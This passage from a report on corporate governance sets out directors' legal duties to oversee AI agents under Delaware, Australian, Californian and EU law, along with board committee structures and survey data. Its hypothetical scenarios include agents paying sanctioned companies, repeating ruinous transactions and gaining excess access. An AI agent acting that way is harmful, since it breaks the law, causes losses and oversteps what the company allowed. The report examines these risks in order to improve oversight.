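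- Some were too vague. The directors knew that the aviation regulator had opened investigations, but the complaint did not show that they knew what all of these were about.
- Some came with a plan. Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete, and the board's reports showed no real improvement from 2021 to 2023, but they also described new training and a search for the causes.
- Some had no link to the accident. For example, the amount of debris left in aircraft was above Boeing's internal limit, but debris did not cause the blowout.

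The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and noted that Boeing had delayed production increases when problems arose.

#### What the contrast shows

In two cases, the same judge applied the same test to the same company and reached opposite results. The clearest difference is that the board had built a reporting system between the two, which is good evidence that a working system protects directors.

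It is much weaker evidence that such a system protects passengers, because the regulator found 97 alleged breaches of its rules after the blowout. Zurn also did not find that the directors had done well. A demanding director might have insisted on more after hearing for the third year that false certifications were not falling, but the judge only had to decide whether the complaint pointed to bad faith. Neither case went to trial, and in both the judge worked from the shareholders' allegations and the company's records. The accidents also differed greatly in scale.

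Law firms disagree about how much the second ruling changed. Wachtell Lipton (2026) says it reaffirmed settled law, while Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think it may have reduced directors' exposure. Both can be right, because the ruling kept the existing test for liability but showed how much bad news a board can receive without meeting that test. Skadden (2026) notes that the ruling came while other states were trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors.

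Zurn's refusal to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty is the most useful part of the ruling for the manufacturer. Directors now have more to fear from having no record of near misses and failed stop tests than from having one, though some may worry that such a record would help shareholders sue. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, make sure problems are escalated and fixed, and record their own involvement as they go.

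### Applying the test to agents

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The August ruling on Boeing did not concern AI either, so what follows is prediction.

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the legal standard itself. Directors don't need to understand how a model works, but they do need to know what role it plays, have someone validate and review it, and make sure that reports of problems can reach them. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on competent managers and experts, but Matera warns that this will not protect a board that delegates the matter and never reviews it.

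#### When an alert is a red flag

There is a reasonable case for treating agents' alerts as red flags. A log can record exactly which limit an agent broke, when, and how often. If that information reaches the board, directors will find it hard to claim they did not understand it.

Most alerts are ambiguous, and directors never see most of them. The 212 blocked actions in the sample report suggest a problem with the new model, but they also show that the limit worked. After the Boeing ruling, a court would probably treat the figure as a caution, like the debris in the aircraft. Crossing a threshold the company set for itself does not prove bad faith.

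Suppose instead that three reports in a row show the agent paying companies under sanctions. Management offers no plan, and the committee moves on to the next item. The payments break the law, the directors know about them, and any penalty would be for the conduct the reports described. It is hard to see how the directors could call their inaction a business judgment.

Matera identifies another kind of warning, a sign that the monitoring itself has stopped working. If an AI system that screens transactions raises fewer alerts while outside complaints increase, directors who know this and do nothing may be consciously disregarding their duty. The manufacturer already has such a sign, because its reviewers are catching fewer planted errors. The idea suits agents well, but the Boeing ruling may limit it, since a judge could find a general warning about weak monitoring too remote from the loss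 that followed.

Keeping bad news out of the board papers would be a poor way to protect directors, even though they cannot consciously ignore an alert that never reaches them. Blue Bell's managers chose what the board heard about safety, and the court counted that against the directors. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have oversight duties within their own areas, so a manager who hides a failed stop test could be personally liable.

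#### Whether agents are central to the business

Matera thinks AI can become mission critical when a company depends on it to comply with the law. For example, if a bank relies on AI to detect money laundering and the system fails, the bank may be breaking the law thousands of times a day.

Courts, however, have so far applied the label "mission critical" to risks, such as food safety and aircraft safety, not to tools. The manufacturer could not operate without paying its suppliers, but that doesn't make the invoice agent's errors comparable to listeria in ice cream. An agent that decides which finished products pass their safety tests is much closer to those risks, even if it makes only 50 decisions a day.

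The second view fits the cases better. A board should therefore ask what law or safety risk an agent's work bears on. It can learn little about this from the number of actions the agent takes or the size of its budget.

#### Why a loss should not be enough

Delaware judges distinguish a company's legal risks from its business risks. Directors may not let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over how much commercial risk it takes. The closest case to a runaway agent may be a 2022 suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into customers' systems. The court dismissed the suit. In a passage that Zurn quotes, the judge wrote that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though one could imagine an extreme case that would.

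Shareholders can object that they lose the same money whether or not the company broke the law. An agent that repeats a lawful but stupid transaction, as Knight Capital's router repeated its orders, could ruin a company as thoroughly as a crime. A board that never asked about the risk seems to deserve some of the blame.

Decisions about agents are unusually hard to judge by their results. Nobody can yet reliably predict how an agent will perform on long tasks, so two equally careful boards could approve similar agents and get very different results. If a loss were enough for liability, directors would also have reason to reject an agent that makes fewer errors than the clerks it replaces, because keeping the clerks would carry no risk of a lawsuit. Even when directors are not liable, shareholders can vote out those whose judgment they no longer trust.

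These arguments are stronger for directors who make honest mistakes than for those who could have asked a simple question and didn't. Delaware's standard also excuses much of this failure to ask.

### The suit against Alphabet's board

On 11 November 2026 Phil Rosen, a shareholder in Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed a derivative suit in a federal court in California against 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), the complaint alleges an unlawful strategy of training AI models on pirated datasets and extracting voiceprints from recorded speech. Rijo's *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (2026) reports that the complaint also links the risks of these practices to $169.6 billion of share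 buybacks. No court has ruled on these claims.

The case is about how Alphabet built its models, not about agents acting for a company. Rosen's main theory is that the leadership chose to break the law for profit, which goes further than alleging poor monitoring. Delaware recognises such claims, but the best-known example, from 2011, concerned Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws openly. Whether training on copyrighted work is unlawful is much more contested.

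The complaint accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags amid a "tidal wave of litigation", according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. If a judge accepts that lawsuits against a company can put its directors on notice, a series of customers' claims about an agent the company deploys might do the same. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar shareholder suit against Apple's leadership.

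### Australia's duty of care and diligence

In Australia, section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, so a claimant need not prove bad faith. The companies regulator, ASIC, can bring the case itself and seek fines and disqualification.

ASIC sued the whole former board of Star Entertainment, a casino group, over this duty. Star had dealt for years with Suncity, a business that brought in wealthy gamblers and had reported criminal links. It had also let customers use Chinese bank cards for gambling, which the card company prohibited, and had hidden this from its own bank. On 5 March 2026 the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. It cleared all seven non-executive directors,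 according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

The directors won largely because the judge, Michael Lee, found that the information they had did not trigger a duty to enquire. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* explains that this duty arises when directors learn something that would make a prudent director suspicious, and that until then they may rely on management without checking its work. Lee was still uneasy about minutes that recorded few hard questions, and rejected the argument that the board papers were too long to read in full, since directors can control how much they receive.

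The executives knew more and did not pass it on. In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*). Both are appealing against the findings.

Bekier tried to rely on Australia's version of the business judgment rule. The defence failed because, on his own evidence, he had not considered the matter, so he had made no judgment for the rule to protect. An executive who let an agent's permissions grow one request at a time, without ever deciding how much authority it should have, could face the same difficulty.

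The table applies both systems to the manufacturer. No court has ruled on facts like these, so the answers are estimates.

| What happens | Directors' position in Delaware | Directors' position in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The board discusses the six warnings, raises the agent's limit and loses $8 million | Very probably safe, because it made an informed business decision | Less certain, because ASIC could argue that a careful director would have wanted the warnings resolved first |
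| A vendor's update removes an approval, and managers who know do not tell the board | Probably safe, though the managers may not be | Probably safe, while the managers are in a similar position to Star's executives |
| The board never asks for reports on an agent that runs product safety tests, and faulty products injure customers | At risk on the first route, as at Blue Bell | At risk, without any need to prove bad faith |
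| Three reports show payments to companies under sanctions, and the board does nothing | At serious risk on the second route | At serious risk, including of disqualification |

In both systems, a manager who keeps bad news from the board is often in more danger than the directors who never heard it.

### The company's own liability

A company can be liable even when its directors are not. *Star penalty marks first contested AML/CTF issue* (Neilson, 2026) reports that in October 2026, months after the directors' acquittal, the Federal Court penalised two of Star's companies for breaching anti-money-laundering law. In most cases where AI agents cause harm, the company will probably have to pay but its directors will not.

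Companies have already tried to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

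The case has limited weight as a precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and because the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning applies more strongly to an agent. If a company is responsible for what its software tells a customer, it can hardly deny responsibility when the software refuses a refund or cancels a booking.

California has put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A claimant still has to prove the case, and the company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the blame with someone else. The manufacturer could therefore still blame its vendor's faulty update.

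### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It calls them deployers, and most of their duties concern "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing an individual's credit. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
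- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell employees before using such a system at work

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as machinery. The Act's bans on certain practices, including most uses of AI to read employees' emotions, have applied since February 2025.

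The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, since paying suppliers is not on the Act's list. But a company that sets a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may legally become the system's provider, with much heavier duties than a deployer has. Management could repurpose an agent this way in an afternoon by changing an instruction, which is another reason to keep the agent inventory up to date.

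The Act puts these duties on the company and creates no new personal liability for directors. It could still affect them indirectly, because it makes some weak oversight illegal as well as risky for the business. Knight Capital's missing controls, for example, broke the SEC's market access rule. Without that rule, they would have been only an expensive mistake. From December 2027, a board told that no trained person is supervising an agent that screens European job applicants would have been warned of a legal violation. A Delaware judge would then have less reason to treat the directors' failure to act as a business judgment.

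## How boards organise this oversight and what surveys find

A board should decide, in writing, who oversees the company's AI agents, to avoid the kind of gap in responsibility that Boeing's shareholders alleged in their first lawsuit. It can oversee them itself, assign the job to an audit, risk or technology committee, or set up a new committee for AI.

### Choosing a committee

Large American companies organise board oversight of AI in different ways. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) reviews what the very large US companies in the S&P 100 told shareholders before their 2025 annual meetings. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which recommends to shareholders how to vote. Of the companies reviewed, 54% disclosed that the board or a committee oversees AI. Of those that did, 37% left oversight with the full board and 63% named a committee, usually audit or technology.

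When the full board oversees AI, it can tie AI to strategy, and every director hears the same report. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) recommends that the full board normally oversee AI strategy, while each committee oversees the part closest to its own work. The drawback is that a full board has little time for detail. Tobias (2026), in *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)*, imagines an Australian board that has nine minutes before lunch to decide whether an agent should keep its access to the customer database. A board with that little time can approve limits, but it will probably not notice that reviewers are catching fewer of the errors planted to test them.

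Henderson and Smith's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that companies giving this oversight to an existing committee usually choose the audit committee. That committee already oversees internal controls and hears from the internal auditors. But audit committees are busy, and many are unsure about AI. In a spring 2026 survey of audit partners by the Center for Audit Quality, an American body that represents audit firms, 57% listed AI governance among audit committees' biggest challenges, ahead of cybersecurity at 51% (Corporate Board Member, *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 2026). In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, 82% of close to 250 committee members called their oversight of AI governance emerging or limited.

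Lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle for audit committees than lack of time. If a committee meets eight times a year for three hours, discussing agents for half an hour every quarter takes 2 of its 24 hours. But a committee of accountants may neglect agents that barely affect the accounts, such as one that ranks job applicants. Audit committees are also less likely than other committees to have their AI duties written into their charters, according to a review of Fortune 100 filings on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Without written duties, directors may each assume that someone else is overseeing the agents.

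Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox* suggests a technology committee, because the audit committee already has so much to do. Henderson and Smith, of the accounting firm EY, report that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 10% in 2018. EY's 2025 figure was 13% (Morrison 2025, *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways*). A technology committee has more time for detail, but the board needs several directors who can serve on it. If the committee also champions spending on technology, it may be slow to accept that an agent should lose its permissions. Banks and insurers can use their risk committee, which already compares results with the board's risk appetite.

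A new AI committee makes clear who is responsible, but it treats AI as a separate subject even though agents work in purchasing, payroll and sales. If an AI committee reviewed the manufacturer's invoice agent while the audit committee reviewed segregation of duties, each could miss that the agent had combined two duties. Other directors might also stop thinking about AI when they discuss strategy. Boards already have this problem with technology and staff, which they often oversee separately, according to Deloitte's *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI*.

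Companies can also divide oversight by subject. Wenger describes how Lockheed Martin's full board keeps primary oversight of AI, while one committee considers its use in accounting, another considers its use in classified programmes, and a third considers the ethics training of developers. Citigroup uses its technology committee to oversee AI, and Meta uses the committee that oversees privacy and product compliance.

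The audit committee is probably the best choice for the manufacturer, because the company's riskiest agent pays suppliers. The full board would still approve the risk appetite and which decisions are reserved for people. A company whose agents run its main product has a better case for a technology committee. In either case, the committee's charter should mention agents by name and specify which matters go back to the full board.

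### An executive owner, internal audit and outside assurance

The committee needs one executive who can answer for all the company's agents. The head of accounts payable owns the invoice agent but cannot answer for a supplier database that 30 agents share. PwC says the title of the executive responsible for all the agents matters less than clear accountability.

IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) reports that 76% of surveyed organisations have a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. Given how fast the share rose, many of these officers probably added the title to an existing job. If a chief AI officer's bonus depends on how quickly the company adopts AI, the board should have another source of information about failures.

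Internal auditors, the employees who test the company's controls, can give the board a second source of information. They usually report to the audit committee so that managers cannot suppress bad news. They should not approve an agent's permissions or run its checks, because they would then be auditing their own work. They may also lack the skills to audit agents. When the Center for Audit Quality asked audit partners about the main obstacles to controlling AI at their largest client, 33% cited too little in-house expertise and control capability, the most common answer.

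Outside assurance covers less than directors may expect. External auditors have reason to test an agent that pays invoices, because its payments affect the accounts, but little reason to test one that answers customers' complaints. A company can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but this certifies the company's procedures and does not show that a particular agent works. For an agent that could cause a large loss, the board could pay an outside firm to test it by attacking it, planting errors and trying to stop it.

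### A technical expert or general competence

Directors want their boards to know more about AI, but when they recruit, more of them prioritise cultural fit than specialised expertise. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% chose AI when asked to pick up to three skills their board needs to strengthen. When evaluating a candidate, 81% consider fit with the board's culture very important, compared with 27% for specialised expertise. The 27% figure may understate demand for AI skills, because the question grouped AI with cybersecurity and sustainability.

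Directors with AI expertise are still rare. Henderson and Smith found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, but they cited it for only 5% of all directors. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives 2.7% for 2025. Companies write these descriptions themselves, and "AI experience" could mean designing AI models or chairing a company that bought them.

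An expert on the board can tell when management's answer is evasive. If a manager says the new model is safer, an expert will ask which tests it passed and whether those tests resemble the company's work. But the other directors may defer to the expert and stop asking questions. Expertise also goes out of date quickly because agents are improving fast. A director who left the industry in 2024 could badly underestimate what agents can do.

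Most of the questions in the manufacturer's quarterly report require no knowledge of how a model works. All directors should be able to ask how many payments someone checked, what the agent could do without approval, and when staff last stopped it. They can hire an adviser for technical questions and replace the adviser when the technology changes. A specialist director makes most sense where agents affect customers' safety or most of the company's revenue.

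### Do committees and experts improve results?

No study has yet shown that a particular committee or kind of director reduces losses from AI agents. The consultancy Protiviti and the recruitment platform BoardProspects surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide in late 2025. According to Content Engine's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 63% of organisations reporting a high return on AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting a low return.

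The gap of 50 percentage points doesn't show that discussion raises returns. A company that has spent heavily and done well has more to discuss. The same person reported both the return and the board's habits, so an enthusiast might exaggerate both. Financial return is also a poor measure of oversight, because an agent with too much access can be very profitable until it fails.

Older research on technology also leaves cause and effect unclear. Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT found in 2019 that large American companies with at least three "digitally savvy" directors had 38% higher revenue growth than the others. Fast-growing companies may find it easier to attract such directors, or may be in industries that employ more digitally savvy people.

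In cybersecurity, the closest comparison, Julia Higgs and colleagues found in 2016 that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a security breach than companies without one. The link came mainly from recently formed committees. Companies may have set these up because they already faced more attacks, and a good committee may also lead a company to find and disclose breaches it would otherwise have missed. They also found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee, which suggests that investors saw some value in having one.

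Boeing's safety committee met often but did not prevent the door plug accident. A board should therefore choose a structure for practical reasons, such as who has time and who will see the whole problem, and judge it by whether the company finds and fixes faults sooner.

### How many companies use agents, and what reaches the board

The largest recent survey is IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026). The research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 senior executives for IBM in September 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. They worked in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026).

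In IBM's survey, eight in ten said that an AI-related incident had reached their "board or C-suite" in the past year. The C-suite means top executives, so the figure may include incidents that no director heard about, and IBM gives no separate number for boards. IBM also defines incidents broadly, to include agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions driven by AI and security breaches, so one leaked file reported only to the chief technology officer would count.

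Of the organisations that had an incident, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that the rest may have fixed the problem in other ways, such as training or a software change. If engineers removed an agent's excess access, for example, the company might not need a new policy.

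Of IBM's respondents, 35% said they were running agents in production, meaning in real work, though this can mean just one agent that sorts emails. Surveys that count trials give much higher numbers. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents somewhere in the business and another 39% were experimenting with them, so adoption could be reported as either 23% or 62%.

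IBM also found that only 17% of respondents named the chief information or technology officer as responsible for harm caused by agents, though this was the most commonly named role. IBM presents this as an accountability gap, but the result could be the same if every company had one clearly responsible executive and the role varied between companies.

American surveys suggest that more boards discuss AI than set metrics for it. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), more than 62% of respondents set aside time for AI at full board meetings. An NACD table shows that, of 146 respondents asked what their boards had done about AI, only 6% said they had set metrics for management's reports and 27% said they had written AI into committee charters. In the survey by Protiviti and BoardProspects, 26% discussed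 AI at every meeting. None of these questions was specifically about agents, and boards can discuss AI without receiving regular reports on it.

Published figures often seem to conflict because they count different things.

| Subject | Higher figure | Lower figure | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board responsibility for AI | 98% of executives say their company has assigned it (IBM) | 54% of S&P 100 companies disclose it (Wenger) | Companies don't disclose everything, and executives may describe their own company generously |
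| A committee for AI | 26% have a dedicated board AI committee (IBM) | 6% set up a technology committee to oversee AI (NACD) | Different countries, dates and kinds of committee |
| AI as a business risk | 83% of S&P 500 companies disclose it (PR Newswire) | 36% of the Fortune 100 companies reviewed list it separately (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) | A mention is easier to find than a separate entry |
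| AI experience | 37% of S&P 500 companies (Henderson and Smith) | 5% of S&P 500 directors (Henderson and Smith) | One experienced director is enough for a company to count |

The figures in the last row are consistent with each other. If 5% of directors have AI experience and each board has 11 members, about 43% of boards (1 − 0.95¹¹) would have at least one such director by chance.

The survey sponsors IBM, PwC, Deloitte and Protiviti all sell services to companies concerned about AI. This affects which questions they ask and which results they headline, though it doesn't make their figures wrong. Audit partners, who see their clients' controls, give less favourable assessments than executives do. Only 6% described AI governance at their largest client as advanced.

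### Agents that nobody approved

Business units can introduce agents without asking anyone. A sales manager might switch on an agent in the customer database, or an analyst might ask a coding tool in plain language to build one that runs under the analyst's own login. Neither has to request a budget, so the usual purchasing checks don't happen. People often do this because the approved route is slow, and a ban may only make them hide it.

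Surveys are a better measure of executives' unease about this than of its extent. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories, conducted with help from Oxford Economics in early 2026. In the results that IBM (2026) announced in June, 70% said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. The question covered all technology, not just AI, and executives could not report deployments they did not know about. In NACD's 2025 table, only 23% of respondents reported an audit of where their company was using AI.

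A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by searching twice, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the manufacturer finds 40 agents by checking suppliers' bills and 30 by checking software logins, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 agents

The two searches found 50 different agents, so about ten are probably still missing. If 46 are fully registered, coverage is 77%, not the 92% in the sample report. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Both searches would miss an agent that runs on a free account under an employee's login, so the true number is probably higher.

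In IBM's October survey, 54% of respondents said their governance of AI used by vendors and partners had gaps or limitations. Only 21% continuously monitored the risk from this AI, and 13% required independent assurance or certification.

### Investors and insurers

Investors mostly ask for disclosure. In a 2024 Glass Lewis survey cited by Wenger, 65% of US investors wanted every company to explain clearly how its board oversees AI. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission made a non-binding recommendation that companies define what they mean by AI and describe the board's oversight of it.

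Few directors are likely to lose their seats over AI oversight. Glass Lewis, under a voting policy introduced for 2025, may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, but it generally won't do so without such harm. Henderson and Smith report that S&P 500 directors won 96% support on average in 2026, and that chairs of audit, risk and technology committees won 97%. Wenger reports that some AI-related proposals at Meta had high support among outside shareholders, but the company's share structure gives insiders most of the votes.

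Better disclosure would not necessarily mean better oversight, since a company can describe a committee that rarely discusses agents. This may become harder to hide. Henderson and Smith found that investors increasingly use AI to compare companies' filings with other evidence, such as job postings and employees' reviews.

Insurance could affect directors more directly. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays legal costs and many settlements when someone sues directors over how they did their job. It does not normally replace money the company has lost. If the invoice agent paid $8 million to a fraudster, the manufacturer would claim on its crime or cyber insurance. Some crime policies cover this kind of fraud only if it deceived an employee, and here no employee would have seen the request.

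Many D&O policies do not mention AI, so an insurer would probably treat a suit over a failed agent like any other claim of poor oversight. Some insurers want to change that, and in 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for D&O and other liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that exclusion, directors could lose cover for a lawsuit over an agent even if they had overseen it well.

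*Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz, 2026), published by the insurance broker WTW, concludes that many boards lack both the skills and the insurance readiness for AI risks. Tobias suggests that directors ask whether their policy covers decisions that autonomous systems make or influence. The manufacturer's board should get the answer in writing before it renews the policy. It should also check the D&O, crime and cyber policies together, because an agent could cause a loss that none of them covers.
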